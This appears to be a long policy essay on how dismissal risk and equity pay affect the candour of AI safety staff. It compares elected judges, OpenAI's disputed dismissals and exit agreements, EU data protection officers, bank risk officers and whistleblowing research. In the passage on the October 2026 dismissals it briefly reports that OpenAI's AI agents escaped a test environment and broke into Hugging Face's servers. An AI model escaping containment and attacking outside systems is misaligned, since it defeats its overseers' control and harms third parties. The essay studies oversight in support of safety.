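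Maskin and Tirole conclude that tenure works best when the public knows little about the question, good information is hard to obtain, and mistakes take a long time to emerge. The difficulty of obtaining information matters because an official who plans to choose the popular option anyway has little reason to investigate, so in their model insecure officials do less work. Prendergast's model of yes-men raised the opposite worry, that secure pay would make an adviser lazy.

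They also consider why bodies that audit elected officials usually don't face election themselves. They tentatively suggest that a monitor accountable to voters would be tempted to pander to the same public as the official it monitored. But they would give tenured officials narrower powers than elected ones, because voters cannot remove a tenured official whose aims are bad.

### Effort and quality

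Tenured judges might still work less or write worse opinions. *Professionals or Politicians* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2010) compared judges on the highest court of every state from 1998 to 2000. Appointed judges wrote slightly better opinions, but elected judges wrote many more. Elected judges were also no less independent, by the paper's measure.

That measure was how willing judges were to disagree with colleagues from their own party. It is a reasonable test of partisanship, but a judge who often disagreed with those colleagues could still lengthen sentences before an election. So the result doesn't contradict the sentencing studies, but it weakens the broader claim that appointed judges are simply better, especially since many appointed judges don't have tenure.

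In *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, Ash and MacLeod (2015) studied state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994. When states relaxed electoral demands or raised salaries, judges wrote better-researched opinions that other judges cited more often. Their work got worse when they were up for election. This is evidence that judges don't need the threat of an election to work hard. But Ash and MacLeod think elections hurt quality mainly by taking up judges' time, so the improvement may have had little to do with feeling safer. Frequent citation also shows only that other judges found an opinion useful, which doesn't establish that its author was candid.

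In a later version of another paper, *The Performance of Elected Officials*, Ash and MacLeod found that sitting judges improved when their state replaced non-partisan elections with uncontested ones, but not when it replaced partisan elections.

Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013), in *To Elect or to Appoint?*, give the strongest support for shielding judges. They estimated that state supreme court judges protected from voters had better information in criminal cases, changed their initial views more often and made fewer mistakes. They had no independent list of correct rulings, so they inferred the mistakes from a statistical model of how judges voted, and the finding is reliable only if that model is.

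Life tenure has drawbacks that shorter protected terms avoid. Judges can pursue their own politics or stay after their abilities decline, as Choi, Gulati and Posner (2013) note in *The Law and Policy of Judicial Retirement*. The US federal system limits the problem of ageing judges by giving those who qualify for a pension full pay whether or not they keep working. A judge can then leave without losing income, and the government doesn't need a power of dismissal that it might abuse.

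### Applying the evidence to AI

The most useful lesson for AI oversight is that even a small risk of losing a job can change an experienced professional's judgment. For AI overseers, though, the change will often be in a different direction. Voters punish judges for leniency, but an AI company loses money when its safety staff object to a release, so those staff are more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. A government regulator may be closer to the judge's position, because people are much more likely to notice if she clears a model that later causes a disaster than if she blocks a safe one.

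A Pennsylvania judge also has several years after each election with little pressure from voters. An at-will employee at an AI company has no such period in which to speak freely, because she could lose her job on any day. The judges' sentencing suggests that a long renewable term would help the employee less as renewal approached. A single fixed term would put her in roughly the position of Washington's retiring judges, except that she would probably need another job afterwards.

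Judges work under checks that many AI overseers lack. They decide in open court, often have to give reasons, and can have their decisions overturned on appeal. Researchers detected the election effect only because they could compare thousands of similar cases. An AI company releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, and keeps much of its safety analysis confidential. An evaluator could skew her findings by as much as Washington's judges lengthened their sentences, and nobody could detect it. The lack of appeal also makes tenure riskier, because a secure evaluator who is careless or wrong may have no one above her to correct the mistake. A second team with access to the same test results could correct some of these mistakes.

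Maskin and Tirole's model suggests giving the strongest protection to people who assess rare and severe dangers. Within days, the public can check an evaluator's claim that a chatbot refuses to insult its users, but years may pass before anyone learns whether she was right that it couldn't help someone make a dangerous virus.

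## Dismissal of safety staff inside AI companies

An AI company can dismiss a safety researcher in a single meeting and need not publish its reasons, whereas an elected judge usually loses office in a public vote. Since 2024, five people who worked on safety at OpenAI have disputed the reasons the company gave for dismissing them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes several prominent dismissals at Google after employees raised ethical or scientific objections. Google often presented these dismissals as security or academic disputes.

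### The disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to press reports that The Decoder summarised. Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, a few months earlier.

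Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner gave a different account. He had written a memo warning that foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal OpenAI's models and research secrets. After a major security incident he shared it with the board, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The alleged leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months before. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Both sides agree that he gave a document to outsiders and differ mainly over how much that mattered.

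Ryan Beiermeister, one of OpenAI's most senior safety executives, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT (CNN, 2026). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) states that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The timing is weak evidence of a reprisal, because a safety executive's job is to raise objections, so almost any dismissal would come soon after one.

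The largest dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact when OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Wang had led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

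OpenAI alleged that the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). A week later, the company added that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

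The three replied in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak wrote elsewhere that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it had not specified any message. In the letter, the three defend him by saying that he tried to follow the rules as they stood, but that the company was still writing them during an unprecedented investigation.

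Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He replied that senior people supported the work, he had kept his managers informed, and he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she later asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking a story to The Information about a model design that is harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to limit such designs.

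They also warned of a chilling effect on colleagues. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, they argued, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas, agreed with their recommendations, and said it was completing contracts with outside evaluators.

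In OpenAI's favour, 394 of its employees had signed a petition that summer to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If the company wanted to punish open disagreement, it could have punished hundreds of other people. But few of them can have worked as closely with outside evaluators as Korbak and Balesni did, and OpenAI's statement that the violations went "beyond" such work suggests that the work was part of the complaint.

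### Why the cases stay unresolved

A company can dismiss someone on genuine grounds and still be retaliating. Suppose 1,000 employees break a rule on confidential documents, and 100 of them are outspoken about safety. The company dismisses 2% of the quiet rule-breakers, or 18 people, and 10% of the outspoken ones, or 10 people. All 28 broke the rule, but at the 2% rate only two of the outspoken employees would have been dismissed, so the other eight lost their jobs because they spoke up.

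Nobody could say which eight. An outsider who looked into any of the ten cases would find a real violation. To see the pattern, the outsider would need records of the 882 quiet employees who broke the same rule and kept their jobs, which only the company could have. Even the managers may not know their own motives. The auditing experiments suggest that a manager who finds a researcher troublesome may sincerely judge the researcher's mistakes more harshly.

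Both sides also have reasons to withhold evidence. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information it says the three mishandled without exposing it further. Former employees who published internal messages to clear their names could break their confidentiality agreements. A lawsuit under a whistleblower statute might make the documents public, but such cases often end in private settlements.

Colleagues have to decide how to behave without knowing who is right. A researcher at OpenAI might believe that Korbak broke the rules but not know which of his messages to METR broke them, so her safest course is to send fewer messages herself. She will also send fewer if she believes that OpenAI punished him for being candid. Either belief raises *p* in the model *V* > *p* × *L*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance of a reprisal. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about the January dismissal: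 hardly anyone could prove that it was retaliation, and the remaining staff learn something from that alone.

An employer wants some of that caution. If the three did mishandle secrets, the dismissals may stop others from doing the same. The caution is harmful when people also avoid conversations that the rules allow. An employer can limit this harm by making its rules clear and stating exactly which one an employee broke. It is unknown how much the October dismissals changed what staff at OpenAI report.

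### What staff say they fear

Surveys could show how common the fear is, but there are few. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety, and attributes their silence to fear of reputational damage. AI workers are a much wider group than the safety staff of the leading companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of those staff stay quiet. Job security would also do little for people who fear for their reputation.

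A more relevant survey comes from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The survey is anonymous and open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare the companies. Because employees choose whether to answer, people with a grievance may be overrepresented, while the most frightened may not answer. Some insiders have told campaigners that they would expect subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using an official reporting channel.

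### Pressure without dismissal

A company can weaken its overseers without dismissing any of them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI rejected the report, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff within existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

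The reorganisation could help or hurt candour. A specialist who sits with the engineers may learn of a problem sooner than a separate team would and have a better chance of getting it fixed. She may also find it harder to object to a release that her own team has spent months preparing. In the same month, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so the reorganisation hadn't stopped the company from acting on a warning.

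Other researchers left because of limits on what they could publish. Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after more than six years there. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that growing restrictions on his research were among his reasons. OpenAI replied that independent work would give him wider impact, and offered him money, computing credits and early access to models. He hesitated to accept because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

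Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who later joined METR, told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team more or less acted as the company's advocacy arm.

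These accounts come from people who had already decided to leave, and a company has legitimate reasons to review what its staff publish. But a publication limit can hide a finding even when its author's job is secure. Job security protects candour towards managers and the board, while other rules determine whether anyone outside the company hears the finding.

### Posts that the law protects

AI companies already promise not to punish people who speak up. OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation, and xAI's safety framework lets employees report breaches anonymously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture but found that the promised protections lacked detail. The main weakness of such promises is that the company decides whether it has kept them. In data protection and banking, European law takes some of that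 decision away from the employer.

#### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. The same requirement applies to companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or handling of sensitive data. The officer, who is often an employee, advises the organisation on the law and checks whether it complies. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer how to perform these tasks or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

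This ban covers only reprisals for doing the job. An employer may still dismiss the officer for another reason, and an officer who suspects a pretext has the same difficulty as Korbak in proving it. German law closes much of this gap. Where a company must have a data protection officer, it can dismiss an employee in that post only for *just cause*, a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice. The protection continues for a year after the employee leaves the post.

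The EU's Court of Justice examined the German rule in *Leistritz* (2022), after a company dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation, intending to give the work to an outside provider. The German courts had found that a reorganisation was not just cause. The EU court held that a country may protect officers this strongly, as long as an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job properly can still be dismissed. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) it repeated this and held that an officer may not have a second role that involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, since she would then be checking her own decisions.

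There is little evidence that legally protecting data protection officers from dismissal makes them more candid. In 2023, data protection authorities from across Europe surveyed organisations and their officers, and the European Data Protection Board published the results the next year. Most officers said they received no instructions about how to do their work, though the authorities also found officers with too few resources or conflicting duties. Officers may be reluctant to tell a regulator that they lack independence. The survey didn't compare protected officers with similar staff who lacked protection, so it can't show what the law changed.

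#### Risk officers in banks

European banking rules cover pay as well as dismissal. A 2013 directive requires banks to pay staff in control functions, such as risk management and compliance, according to how well they do that work and independently of the business units they check. If a trading desk has a record year, the officer who monitors its risks shouldn't receive a larger bonus because of it. The directive also forbids banks from removing their head of risk management without prior approval from the part of the board that supervises the executives.

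The best-known evidence on strong risk officers comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, in which Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score was higher if the company had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer was among the five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

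Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better profits and share returns. They also had lower *tail risk*, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The main doubt is how much the risk officer contributed to these results, because a bank with cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans.

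Even if the officers did reduce risk, the study is only indirect evidence for job security. It measured their rank and pay, and many could still lose their jobs at any time. It treated high pay relative to the chief executive's as a sign of influence, but high pay also gave officers more to lose. The result suggests that overseers need enough standing for executives to listen to them, which a guarantee against dismissal wouldn't provide.

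Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This fits the idea that bad news reaches directors more reliably when it doesn't have to pass through the person it may embarrass. But banks that chose this arrangement may have differed in other ways.

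### An equivalent post in an AI company

An AI company could create a protected post without a new law, because a contract can replace the default of at-will employment. The post would suit the few people who sign the risk assessments before a release. The company would agree to dismiss them only for just cause and to give written reasons. Directors who don't run the company would have to approve the dismissal, and an arbitrator with access to confidential evidence could review it. As *Leistritz* shows, the contract would also have to cover reorganisations, or the company could remove an inconvenient overseer by abolishing her job.

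The bank rule on pay is harder for AI companies to adopt. A bank has many business units, so a risk officer's bonus can be independent of the unit she checks. An AI company may depend on a few models, so an overseer paid in shares would have a stake in the product she was judging, even if her bonus did not depend on it.

The overseer's terms would also need to include access to test results and to the board, and clear rules on what she may tell outside evaluators. With such rules, Korbak could have pointed to the permission he relied on, or OpenAI could have pointed to the limit he crossed.

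Most safety staff wouldn't hold such a post, but they could have a formal way to disagree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests the Differing Professional Opinions process of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. An employee there can submit an objection, for example about the safety of a power plant. A panel considers it, and the employee can appeal the final decision. The paper also warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using such channels, and that retaliation occasionally happens even though most agencies forbid it.

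Employers have good reasons to want the power to dismiss safety researchers. These researchers know how to get around a model's safeguards and what the company plans to release, so a careless or disloyal one could help attackers or competitors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work requires a high degree of trust. A company that suspects a researcher of leaking can't leave her with full access for months while an arbitrator considers the evidence. It could suspend her access and keep paying her, which would protect its secrets and her income. But a suspended researcher can't examine the next model, so a company could also use suspension to silence her.

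Just cause is also easier to show for misconduct than for poor judgment. A researcher who designs weak tests and misses real dangers may never break a rule, yet keeping her could do more harm than a leak. The EU court's exception for officers who lack the necessary skills addresses this problem, but an employer could misuse it, since experts often disagree about whether a safety test was good enough. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might also raise a safety concern to make the dismissal look like retaliation. A fixed term would let the company replace a weak overseer without proving anything against her.

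## Equity as a threat and as a stake

Most safety staff at AI companies own shares in the company they judge, and those shares can bias their judgment in two ways. The company can use the shares as a threat, because it can cancel them, block their sale, or dismiss an employee before they vest. The shares also rise and fall in value with the company's prospects, so employees have a stake in good news even if nobody would punish them for bad news. They may keep that stake even if the company gives up its power to threaten them.

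### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed how OpenAI had used equity to keep former employees quiet. Staff received their equity as units, which entitled them to part of the company's future profits. OpenAI's exit papers made keeping even vested units conditional on staying quiet.

OpenAI began the process by writing to departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units, according to a Vox passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain. A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer. Companies often offer severance pay in return for this promise, but OpenAI offered to let people keep what they already owned.

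Some had much less than 60 days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which reproduces parts of Piper's reports, describes two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. That left little time to find a lawyer for a decision that could be worth millions of dollars.

The release contained more than a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an appeal to former staff to reveal whether they were free to speak, quotes its main clauses. Signers accepted a lifelong ban on making disparaging statements to outsiders "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also accepted liability for all the damages OpenAI might suffer from a breach. They promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

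People who signed the agreement and later broke it could also lose all their vested equity, according to the part of Piper's report that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog. The threat therefore continued long after they left.

When one former employee declined the first version and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his units and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling them. He could normally sell only in OpenAI's own tender offers. Units he could never sell would have been worth little to him unless OpenAI paid out profits or listed its shares.

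The secrecy clause also made silence hard to interpret. An outsider who heard no complaints from former staff might have concluded that they had none. If the agreement had been public, she could at least have given their silence less weight.

#### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left. Refusing put about $2 million of units at risk, which he thought was roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

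In the model *V* > *p* × *L*, a person who thought the loss certain would refuse only if he valued the freedom to criticise at more than $2 million. Piper reported that most former employees gave in. Kokotajlo's refusal protected his right to give opinions and discuss public facts, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen inside the company.

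After Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. By late May Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still held his units.

OpenAI may never have needed to carry out the threat, because the threat alone could persuade people to sign. Someone with a week to decide couldn't know that OpenAI would let them keep their units.

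Piper then published internal documents that cast doubt on the leaders' claims of ignorance. Business Insider reports that Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity in April 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed some of the papers containing clawback provisions, and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the restrictive agreement itself. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

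The signatures show that the power over vested equity was part of the company's legal structure and not just something a personnel officer had put in a letter. They don't prove what Altman knew, because executives sign long documents without reading every clause.

#### Whom the agreements silenced

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. At the time, only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from theirs. The list of former employees included some who had taken senior posts at government AI safety institutes and at the evaluator Apollo Research. Its compilers didn't know which of the people listed had signed, and they removed several who reported that they hadn't.

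Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had signed. In a reply to the appeal, she recalled assuming that the clause couldn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought signing probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and to trust her with confidential information.

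Barnes considered other pressures stronger. Confidentiality agreements stopped people from discussing what they had seen. Companies could also respond informally, for instance by becoming less keen to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Many researchers also wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

This is one person's memory of her own motives, and the experiments on self-serving judgment give some reason to doubt such memories. But if Barnes is right, abolishing the clause would free less speech than one would expect from the sums at stake. Nobody has counted the criticisms that former staff withheld, and some of those who signed may have had no criticism to make.

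### What the companies promise now

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from their promise not to criticise it and removed the clause from future exit papers. The release did not cover mutual clauses, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. In June OpenAI said that current and former staff could sell their units on the same terms.

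Even the release caused confusion. One former employee replied to the appeal that OpenAI now let him criticise it but apparently still barred him from mentioning the agreement, so he couldn't say he had been released. He asked for permission and received it, but a more cautious person might have stayed silent.

OpenAI's promise also didn't change the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any other AI company could still propose similar terms.

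OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, published in January, forbids "any adverse action" against people who use it in good faith. It lists dismissal, demotion and isolation as examples but does not mention equity, although the general wording seems broad enough to cover shutting an employee out of a share sale. The policy's general list of covered people includes employees, interns and contractors but not former employees, the group that signed the exit agreements. An appendix extends the protection to former employees in the European Union, where whistleblower law requires it.

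OpenAI's policy lets staff report to a government authority without telling OpenAI first. But it forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Someone who describes an unreleased model's dangers in a newspaper article may therefore have no protection.

Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models, not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised that people could disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause.

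Some companies have also let equity vest sooner. OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' first shares vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and abolished it that December. Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. Nusca attributes the more generous terms mainly to competition for staff, and reports that xAI made a similar change.

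Removing a vesting cliff helps new employees most. Without the cliff, the researcher with 4,800 stock units would keep 1,100 of them if she left after eleven months. She would still lose the other 3,700, so dismissal would still be expensive for her.

A stock-market listing weakens a different form of control, the company's control over when former employees can sell their shares. Once the temporary limits on selling after Anthropic's offering expire, former employees will be able to sell vested shares to the public without waiting for a tender offer. The company will still control whether current staff stay long enough for their remaining shares to vest.

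### When nobody makes a threat

Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of vested shares and will receive another $2 million over the next two years if she keeps her job. She has written a critical report that would lower the company's value by 5%. The fall would cost her 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, even if her managers thanked her for the report. If the company dismissed her, she would also lose the unvested half, by then worth $1.9 million.

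The earlier model counted only the loss from a reprisal. With shares included, she reports when

*V* > *p* × *L* + *d* × *E*

Here *d* is the fraction by which the report lowers the share price, and *E* is the value of all her shares before the fall. If the chance of dismissal is 5%, the threat (the first term) costs her $95,000 and the stake (the second) costs her $200,000, a total of $295,000. The threat exceeds the stake only if the chance of dismissal is above about 10.5%.

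Different contracts remove different parts of this loss:

| Arrangement | Loss through the share price | Expected loss from dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present terms** | $200,000 | $95,000 | $295,000 |
| **Guaranteed vesting, even after dismissal** | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| **Future pay in cash, vested shares kept** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| **Future pay in cash, vested shares sold** | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
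| **Guaranteed cash, vested shares sold** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the last three rows, $2 million in cash replaces the unvested shares. The table leaves out her basic salary, which she could lose under any of these arrangements.

Guaranteed vesting keeps an overseer from losing her unvested shares, but she still loses money if the share price falls. Paying her in cash protects her from a fall in the price only if she also sells the shares she already owns, and her pay still depends on keeping her job. To remove both risks, a company would have to pay her in cash and owe her the money even if it dismissed her.

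The stake can be much larger than in this example. The average holding of an Anthropic employee was worth $43.9 million at the offering price, so a 5% fall would have reduced it by about $2.2 million. But most safety findings never reach investors. An internal memo that delays a release by two weeks may not affect the share price, in which case its author has only a reprisal to fear.

Shares can also give an evaluator a reason to speak. Suppose that ignoring the problem creates a 25% chance of a disaster that would cut the company's value by 40%. Silence would then cost her an average of 10% of her holding, or $400,000, twice what she would lose through the share price by reporting. Companies usually defend employee equity as a way to make staff care about the long run.

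The argument works only if she would still own the shares when the disaster happened and the company would have to pay for most of the damage. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, millions of people might suffer losses that the company never had to pay for. An evaluator who cared only about her shares would give those losses too little weight.

### Evidence from ordinary employees

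The best-known study of equity and silence, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examined stock options for ordinary employees at companies accused of publishing false accounts. False accounts usually raise a company's share price by making it look more successful than it is, so employees with options gain while the deception lasts.

The sample came from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. It covered 784 cases at 663 companies and 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The researchers compared these companies with others in a large executive-pay database that faced no such allegation. The figures below come from Posner's (2016) summary.

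| Companies | Average option grants to ordinary employees, as a share of the company's stock |
|---|---|
| **Accused, before the alleged violation** | 2.17% |
| **Accused, during it** | 2.49% |
| **Accused, after it became public** | 1.67% |
| **Not accused** | 1.62% |
| **Accused, with an employee whistleblower** | 1.37% |
| **Accused, without one** | 2.44% |

The last two rows also refer to the period of the alleged violation. Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one, and their employees held more in total, 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47%. Rajgopal's explanation was that companies "compensate you for not speaking up".

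The timing supports him, since grants rose during the alleged violations and fell once the public knew about them. But the accused companies had already made larger grants than other companies before the violations began, so part of the gap probably reflects other differences between the companies. A fast-growing firm that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits. A company without a whistleblower may also have hidden the fraud from most of its employees.

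Call and his colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial", because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. The sample also omits companies whose employees kept a fraud so quiet that nobody sued.

For AI companies, the most important gap is that the study had no data on vesting. It can't show whether employees feared losing unvested options or wanted the share price to stay high. Guaranteed vesting would help only with the fear of losing options.

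In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson describe an experiment on 211 people. They varied whether imaginary options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were currently worth anything. People whose options would vest soon were more willing to report a fraud when the options were valuable, while people who had longer to wait were more willing when the options were worthless.

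The first result is odd, because people about to receive valuable options seem to have the most to lose. Some may have planned to sell their stock first and report afterwards, which would be illegal insider trading. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud. The experiment deserves little weight, since it measured what people expected to do in an invented case and the researchers were still substantially revising the paper. They also cite earlier work by Rose, Brink and Norman, who found that people with stock they could sell freely were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. That fits the argument that shares encourage candour only if their owner has to keep them.

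Other research on ordinary employees' stock options has found both harms and benefits. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when employees received more options, mainly by changing business decisions rather than the accounts. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. Yet *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* found that such options reduced injuries at work. It tested whether the options caused the reduction by using a change in accounting rules that made companies count options as an expense.

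These results may be compatible. Preventing an accident saves the company money, so an employee with options gains from it. Exposing a fraud lowers the share price it had inflated, so the same employee loses. In an AI company, an evaluator with shares might work harder to repair a faulty safeguard but hesitate to tell the board that a release should stop.

### Cash or equity for evaluators

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl noted that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. Those people therefore risk losing large sums if they warn that a model is unsafe. Scholl argued that companies could avoid this conflict of interest by paying them in cash.

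In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that companies could afford to replace employees' equity. He estimated that mid-level technical staff earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees would cost around $600 million a year. But few employees assess risks, and replacing the equity of a group of 50 would cost about $30 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily pay.

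Choosing the 50 is harder because evaluators run the tests, but the decision about what to do with the results belongs to executives, who usually own far more shares. At Anthropic, an evaluator on a cash salary would still answer to leaders with stakes of up to $20 billion. Cash pay could make her report more candid without making those leaders more willing to read it.

An evaluator may also start the job holding equity she can't easily get rid of. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work, and said she would have done so sooner if OpenAI had offered more chances to sell. The company didn't let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague. In 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the proceeds. Such a pledge removes much of the personal gain, but a donor who cares about the charity still has a reason to want a high price.

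#### The value of a costly warning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave what he considered the strongest objection to Scholl's proposal. If evaluators own as much equity as everyone else, they lose money by opposing a release. Their opposition is then a *costly signal*, an act people are unlikely to choose unless they mean it, so colleagues can see that it is sincere. Ordinary employees may also trust an evaluator whose pay and position resemble their own. If the company treats evaluators as a separate group, the rest of the staff may see them as rivals and resist their decisions.

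The earlier example of 1,000 systems shows what a costly signal might achieve. Without suppression, evaluators raise 260 alarms, of which 180 concern dangerous systems. Suppose the cost of speaking leads them to drop the alarms they trust least, 60 false ones and 30 true ones. Of the remaining 170 alarms, 150 are correct. An alarm's chance of being correct rises from 69% to 88%, so executives have more reason to act on each one. But the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous also rises, from 2.7% to 6%.

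Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on whether executives ignore sound warnings or evaluators withhold them. More convincing warnings could help with the first problem, but the cost of speaking makes the second worse. Greenblatt identified this as a key question, along with how much the conflict of interest distorts evaluators' judgment.

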